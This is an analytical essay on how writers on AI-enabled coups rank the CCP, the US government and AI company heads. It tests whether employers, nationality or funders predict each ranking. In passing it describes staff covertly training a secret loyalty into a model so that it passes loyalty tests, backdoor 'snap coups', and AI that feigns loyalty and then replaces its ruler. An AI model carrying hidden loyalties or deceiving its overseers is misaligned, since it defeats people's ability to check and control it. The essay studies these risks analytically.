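Schmidt has a larger stake. In July 2025, as chief executive of Swift Beat, he signed an agreement to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). Ukraine buys the drones at cost, but the paper Schmidt co-wrote recommends domestic drone manufacturing, which could bring a drone maker more profitable orders. He and his co-authors also oppose a government project to build superintelligence, which they expect would divert AI chips to a compound in the American desert. That would presumably leave fewer chips for companies such as xAI.

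Forethought depends on private donors. Two wealthy people paid for its early work, but its launch announcement didn't name them, so readers couldn't check from it whether the donors had money in AI companies. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought set out a basic budget of $4.1 million for 2026 and asked for $3.9 million to last until June 2027, partly for further work on AI-enabled coups. It also advises staff at frontier AI companies, and its *Donate* page quotes praise from people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forethought still describes the leaders of such companies as possible coup plotters, which it would be unlikely to do if its main aim were to please the companies.

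The AI Now Institute became independent in mid-2022 and takes no corporate money. It says the foundations that support it don't influence its findings. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network among the institute's funders in 2024, and Microsoft Research and DeepMind among its earlier funders. The MacArthur Foundation has announced $2 million for the institute's work on national security and AI.

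Some of these foundations share AI Now's worries. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants to Shape* lists MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar among the ten founding partners of Humanity AI, a joint initiative. In the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, says the stakes are "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies".

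The table compares these authors with four others. It lists the country where each author works rather than their citizenship, because that country has more power over what they can publish.

| Work | Employer and money | Base | First-named actor | Treatment of the author's own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract | United States | CCP | Democracies second, AI companies last of four |
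| Anthropic, paper about 2028 | Anthropic | United States | CCP | Abuse by American companies or the US government not discussed |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | His own AI investment fund | United States | CCP | Fears company heads, trusts the US government |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, xAI, Swift Beat | United States | Any state that seeks dominance | Criticises an American bid for monopoly, but lists no company as a threat |
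| Forethought's report on coups | Nonprofit with private donors | The West | Company leaders, heads of state and officers, unranked | Western leaders included |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | United States | Misaligned AI, then American executives and officials | American leaders included |
| Brennan and colleagues, *Artificial Power* | AI Now, with money from foundations | United States | Large American technology companies | US government blamed for helping them |
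| Chinese Foreign Ministry, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* | The Chinese state | China | US government | No comparison with the CCP |
| Cai Cuihong's article in Qiushi | Fudan University; the CCP published the article | China | US government and American companies | Outside the article's subject |
| Lao Dongyan's essay on facial recognition | Tsinghua University | China | Chinese public authorities | Fears them more than companies |

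### How many works fit

The employer hypothesis applies to six of the ten works, and four of them fit it. Three of the six come from the AI industry or people with ties to it (Amodei, Anthropic, and Hendrycks and colleagues), and three come from the Chinese state or its universities (the Foreign Ministry, Cai and Lao). Anthropic's paper, the ministry's text and Cai's article leave out the author's own side. Hendrycks and colleagues name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as the threats to national security, and mention the owners of compute only briefly near the end.

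The exceptions are Amodei and Lao. Amodei lists AI companies and thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, probably isn't enough to govern them. But he ranks them last, which could also count as sparing his own industry. If it does, five of the six fit the pattern.

Five of the ten works fit the rival hypothesis: Amodei's essay, Anthropic's paper, Aschenbrenner's essays, the ministry's text and Cai's article. The first two come from the same company, so four out of nine is a fairer count. Lao is an exception, and so are most of the Western researchers, who name Western leaders or companies. Forethought's case is a little less clear, because Davidson's order of countries depends on whether he ranks them by likelihood or by importance.

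Business interests predict the seven Western rankings better than nationality does. All three works that rank the CCP first come from an AI company or the founder of an AI fund, while none of the three from nonprofits ranks a foreign rival first. *Superintelligence Strategy* is the exception, since two of its three authors have run companies, yet it warns against an American bid for dominance as well as a Chinese one.

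This pattern could easily be due to chance. If three of the seven works were picked at random to put the CCP first, all three would be in the business group about one time in nine. If Anthropic's two texts are counted as one, the chance rises to one in five. The pattern also wasn't one of the original hypotheses, so it would need testing on a new set of works.

The funder hypothesis is the hardest to test because few of these authors have outside donors with public views. AI Now and Forethought do, and both fit the hypothesis. AI Now's donors worry about a handful of companies. A programme officer at Longview Philanthropy, which recommends Forethought to donors, praises Forethought's influence on how AI labs think about coups.

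Hendrycks fits this pattern less well. The trade publication VentureBeat reported that he received money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has also endorsed Forethought. One funder has supported both a researcher who warns mainly about rival states, terrorists and AI itself, and a group that warns about presidents and company heads. The funder's priorities may help explain why both study catastrophes, but not why they focus on different threats. AI Now's earlier donors are also an exception, since the institute now criticises Microsoft and Google, which owns DeepMind.

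### Which way the influence runs

Ten hand-picked works can't settle these questions, and a different selection would change the counts. Replacing Lao's essay with another official Chinese attack on the United States would raise the rival count from five to six and the employer count from four to five. Adding more safety research wouldn't help much, because its authors influence one another. For example, Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours called Forethought's research one of the main influences on a new list of the world's most pressing problems, which ranks extreme power concentration second.

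Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a job or a grant had changed anyone's mind, because people tend to join, and donors tend to fund, organisations whose views they share. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, the head of Forethought describes raising money mostly from "highly-aligned private donors". Good Ventures, a philanthropic funder, decided that Forethought didn't suit its preferences. AI Now had already argued in 2023 that AI was concentrating power in Big Tech, and MacArthur's grant is meant to expand the institute's existing work.

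Donors can still influence which risks researchers study without changing anyone's opinion. When Forethought launched its fundraising appeal, it had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. If donors had lost interest in coups, fewer researchers would be writing about them. The number of papers that warn about an actor therefore depends partly on what donors will pay for, and isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous that actor is.

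Following one author through a change of job would test the employer hypothesis better than comparing different authors. Aschenbrenner, a rough example, writes that he used to oppose heavy government involvement in AI, as he did in other industries, "until I joined an AI lab". Working at OpenAI seems to have turned him against leaving superintelligence to companies like his employer, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

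He might have changed his mind because of what he learned there. Insiders see results before the public does and know how well a company guards its secrets. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had held up or were on track. For example, Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would improve by using more computation before they answered, and that electricity would limit data centre construction. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner deserves credit for these forecasts even after allowing for his inside information.

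Aschenbrenner's political forecasts did much worse. By May 2026 the leading companies hadn't merged into a government project, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AI. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may still be right. Judging who would misuse AI to take power is mostly political forecasting. Insiders' technical knowledge is therefore a good reason to listen to them about how soon an AI-enabled coup might be possible, but a much weaker reason to accept their view of who would attempt it.

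### When an author's interest should matter

An author with an interest can still be right. Amodei's warning about mass surveillance would be just as strong or weak if a civil liberties lawyer made it. Readers can check the Foreign Ministry's claims about American chip sanctions against trade records. Ignoring everyone with a stake in AI would exclude many of the people who know most about it.

An author's interest should lower trust when readers have to take the author's word for something. Only Anthropic has full records of the fraudulent accounts that it says Chinese companies used to copy its models. Aschenbrenner's account of why he lost his job is also hard to check, because OpenAI hasn't commented on the details. Disclosure helps readers decide how cautious to be. Dubach notes that financial analysts normally have to disclose such interests, but that no such rule covers essays.

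The weight an author gives each risk factor is just as hard to check. Since Amodei doesn't state his weights, a slight bias in favour of AI companies could move them from second place to fourth without making any sentence in his essay false. So his interest is a better reason to doubt the order of his list than to doubt what he says about each actor.

Omissions call for even more caution because they give readers no argument to examine. An omission can be innocent, so it helps to check whether the author discusses the missing actor elsewhere. Amodei has written about abuse by both AI companies and the US government, so their absence from his company's paper is less worrying. Official Chinese texts about AI never describe the CCP as a possible threat, which makes its omission much more suspicious.

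Criticism of one's own side deserves extra trust, especially if making it harms the author. Amodei's remarks about AI companies did him little harm, and Quartz suggests they help to sell Anthropic as the only company "worrying out loud". Refusing the Pentagon's terms harmed him far more. Aschenbrenner says he gave up almost $1 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Lao criticised her own government in a country where censors later deleted one of her posts. All three probably believe what they write, but they differ on which actor they fear most.

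## Why the rankings disagree

Authors fear different actors for reasons beyond self-interest. They also fear different harms, rank different kinds of things, weigh the same factors differently, and disagree about the facts, especially what AI will be able to do.

| Work | Harm feared | Unit ranked | Time horizon | Heaviest factor | First-named actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's report on coups | Illegitimate seizure of a state | Offices | Plausibly 5 to 10 years from 2025 | Position and opportunity | AI project leaders, heads of state and military officials, unranked |
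| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI-enabled autocracy, at home or worldwide | States and an industry | Probably the next few years | History of repression, for first place | CCP |
| Anthropic's paper about 2028 | Mass repression and a changed balance of power | Regimes | 2028 | Regime type | CCP |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Permanent dictatorship with military dominance | Mostly states | Late 2020s | Regime type | CCP |
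| Hendrycks and colleagues | One state's monopoly on power | States | Undated | Closeness to superintelligence | Any state that seeks dominance |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | Loss of control to AI, or rule by a few people | AI systems, companies and states | 2027 to 2030 | Compute and a lead in AI | Misaligned AI |
| Brennan and colleagues | Corporate power over the economy and politics | Firms | Now | Ownership of infrastructure | Large American technology companies |
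| Chinese Foreign Ministry | American hegemony | States | Now | Control of technology others need | US government |
| Kwet, *Digital Colonialism* | Extraction and dependence | Firms and a state | Now | Ownership of infrastructure | American companies with the US government |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of human influence | None | Gradual, undated | Economies and states that no longer need people | None |
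| Saeri and colleagues' expert survey | Concentrated power and greater inequality | Types of actor, not ranked as threats | By September 2030 | Not asked | None |

The three works about the present name American companies or the US government, which control most of the chips and data centres. The three that rank the CCP first are forecasts, even though the party's best-documented abuses have already happened.

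### Different harms

Rose Hadshar co-wrote Forethought's report on coups and later wrote 80,000 Hours' profile, in which a coup is only one way for power to become concentrated. Comparing the two shows how much a ranking depends on which harm is being considered.

A coup needs force, or soldiers and officials who stand aside, which favours heads of state and generals. The 80,000 Hours profile also describes a route to power that needs neither, which it calls outgrowing the world. After an intelligence explosion, the leading developer might have a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and earn trillions of dollars a year. If it kept the monopoly and grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would hold more than 99% of the world's resources. Governments would still exist, but they might be unable to carry out decisions the developer disliked.

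80,000 Hours calls this speculative, and a government could tax or seize the company long before it became so rich. But an author who feared this outcome most would rank the leading AI company, or the country that hosts it, above any general.

The choice of harm also affects which safeguards look useful. Forethought's researchers want developers to share their best AI with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. Sharing access would do little in the scenario Stead and Hobbs describe, where a developer makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

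Ranking by economic harm could even put different firms at the top. Stead and Hobbs note that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Someone who worried only about economic dependence would have good reason to rank either company first. No work in the table does so, and neither company is well placed to stage a coup.

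### Different units

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a state as a single actor that might dominate other states, while Forethought's researchers ask which official or company head could take over the state. If an American president used AI first against Congress and then against other countries, Hendrycks and colleagues would classify the actor as the United States, and Forethought's researchers would classify him as a head of state.

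*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about how the United States could show restraint in developing powerful AI, defends treating the country's government and AI companies as a single actor. It concedes that the companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build such AI, but notes that the government already buys AI from them for military use and that the two may become more closely intertwined. Treating them as one actor is reasonable in a paper about relations between states, but it would be a poor choice for predicting a coup, where a quarrel between the president and a company head could decide the outcome.

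A ranking can change depending on whether it lists offices or countries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CCP's leaders have a 7% chance of using AI to take or entrench power, an American president has a 5% chance and an American company head has a 4% chance. If the two Americans can't both succeed, their chances add up to 9%, so the CCP would rank first among offices but the United States would rank first among countries.

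Amodei's list ranks a single party, the CCP, alongside "democracies" and "AI companies", which each cover many possible culprits. If the list were ordered by likelihood, this would push the larger groups higher. He says he is ranking by severity, so the effect on his order is less clear.

An author could also rank a unit smaller than the office, such as the staff who give a model its personality and goals late in training. Davidson told AXRP that these staff might be able to add a secret loyalty. Ideally they would collude with the colleagues who test for secret loyalties, but reading those colleagues' code might be enough, because they could then train the model to pass the tests. Rankings of company threats mostly stop at the chief executive and leave these staff out.

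### Different weights

Amodei and Forethought's researchers agree that AI companies have the best access to AI and that heads of state have more political power. They differ most over past conduct. Amodei counts a history of repression as a risk factor, while Forethought's researchers do not. They say in a footnote that they make no claims about how common would-be power-seekers are. They think someone might seize power for personal glory, for an ideology, or to prevent a catastrophe, and a record of repression would be a poor way to predict who might do it for the last reason.

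The table below gives four actors invented scores from 0 to 5 on Amodei's criteria, to show how much his unstated weights could matter. It adds a fourth criterion, the ability to shape an AI's loyalties undetected, to reflect Forethought's concern about secret loyalties.

| Invented scores | CCP | US executive | Non-democratic state with data centres | AI company head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
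| Political power | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| History of repression | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Shaping loyalties unseen | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total: Amodei's criteria, equal weights** | 14 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| **Total: Amodei's criteria, access tripled** | 22 | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| **Total: access and loyalties only** | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Weighting the three criteria equally produces Amodei's order. If access counts three times as much, the company head ranks above the non-democratic state but still below the other two. If only access and hidden loyalties count, the company head ranks first.

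These totals show that readers could accept every score in the table and still disagree about who comes first. They don't prove anything about the true scores, which nobody has measured.

In this example, the choice of criteria matters more than modest changes in their weights. If the other two weights stay at one, the company head passes the non-democratic state when the weight on access exceeds two, the US executive when it exceeds five, and the CCP when it exceeds eight. The CCP stays ahead of the US executive whatever weight access gets, because the two differ only in their history of repression, and they would tie without that criterion.

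The scores could also be multiplied instead of added. Multiplying the three original scores would give 100, 40, 32 and 0, and the company head would stay last however heavily his access was weighted, because he scores zero for repression. That would be a bad reason to ignore him, since AI companies have never had police powers to abuse.

Kim and colleagues, who propose an index of power over AI, cite a handbook on building such measures. The handbook recommends testing how much choices like these change the results, and warns that a badly built index can mislead policymakers. Nobody can run that test on Amodei's list until he publishes his scores and weights.

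### Different beliefs about what AI will do

Jeffrey Ding, a former evangelical, compares Anthropic's beliefs about competition with China to religious dogma in his newsletter ChinAI. But researchers could test one part of their dispute, which is whether armies will take weeks or decades to put new AI to use. They could record when a model first shows a useful military ability and when an armed force starts to use it routinely. The shorter the delay, the stronger the case for fearing the CCP as a threat to other countries.

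Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, explain much larger disagreements in a similar way. They sort experts by how powerful they expect AI to become and whether they think people can control it:

- **Dominance:** the first actor to build superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage". It could cheaply disable its rivals' defences and then stay on top.
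- **Extinction:** superintelligence would be that powerful, but its makers would lose control of it, and humanity would probably die out or permanently lose power.
- **Replacement:** AI takes over much of the work people do, but the basic rules of economics and geopolitics survive. No country conquers all the others.

These assumptions affect both strategy and rankings. People who expect dominance must care who gets superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues consider a clear example of this view, therefore wants the United States to beat China. For people who expect extinction, the winner's nationality hardly matters, and the sensible strategy is for everyone to stop. Those who expect replacement can treat AI as an ordinary technological race and worry about unemployment, propaganda and concentrated wealth, so companies are a more natural first choice in their rankings.

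Amadori and colleagues fear that when governments act on different doctrines, one country might see a rival's AI project as a threat to its survival while the rival sees it as normal industrial policy. They want international agreements without waiting for experts to reach a consensus, because by then it might be too late to negotiate.

Someone inside a state that won the race could still seize control of it. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overrides the country's political and military authorities. An engineer or a hacker might gain that control through a backdoor. Anyone who accepts the dominance doctrine therefore needs to rank the people inside the leading state as well as the states. Aschenbrenner does much more to rank the states than the people.

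Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the doctrines don't fit everyone. They cite Amodei in support of both dominance and replacement, and also quote his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, an estimate that includes deliberate misuse. They place *Gradual Disempowerment* under extinction and *The Intelligence Curse* under replacement, although both describe people losing leverage as AI takes over their work.

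Coups by heads of state are even harder to classify. A robot army too weak to conquer China could still let a president ignore Congress. Amadori and colleagues discuss coups under dominance, although robots that only do soldiers' existing jobs sound like replacement. A reader who rejects dominance might wrongly conclude that coups are not a concern.

Ranking people is still somewhat useful even if the extinction doctrine is right. Davidson told AXRP that a president could stage a coup with AI he wrongly believed was loyal, and would rule until the AI replaced him.

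### Facts that would move several rankings at once

Whether AI can replace a state's soldiers and police affects nearly every ranking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists three groups that might turn an automated army against a country: its foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the army, and those already in power. All three would be more dangerous if robots could do soldiers' jobs, and a company head would have great difficulty holding a country by force without such robots. The best early evidence that robots can replace soldiers would be an army dismissing its infantry because it had robots, since adding drones to human units leaves the soldiers in place.

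Whether one developer gains a large lead matters almost as much. A large lead would make the head of the leading company more dangerous, along with any head of state able to take control of it. It would also make a bid for world dominance more plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that at most one party could win such a race and that it might not be the United States. It also suggests that superintelligence might instead develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt.

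80,000 Hours suggests that the lead could stay small if developers come to rely less on expensive initial training and more on giving models extra computing power while they work. That could let many more companies reach the frontier. Company heads would then fall in most rankings, while heads of state would move much less.

The two facts also interact. If robots can replace soldiers and no developer has a large lead, existing rulers have the advantage, especially autocrats who face little opposition to automating their forces. If one developer has a large lead and robots can't replace soldiers, its chief executive might gain enormous influence through money, hacking and persuasion, but would need the state's cooperation to use force. If one developer has a large lead and robots can replace soldiers, its chief executive becomes a serious rival to heads of state, because the company's AI could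 supply that force.

Better detection of secret loyalties by outsiders would mainly change how companies rank. In the invented example, better audits might cut the company head's score for shaping loyalties from 5 to 2. His total on the last line would then fall from 10 to 7, level with the US executive and behind the CCP. The same audits would make foreign suppliers less dangerous to the countries that buy their AI.
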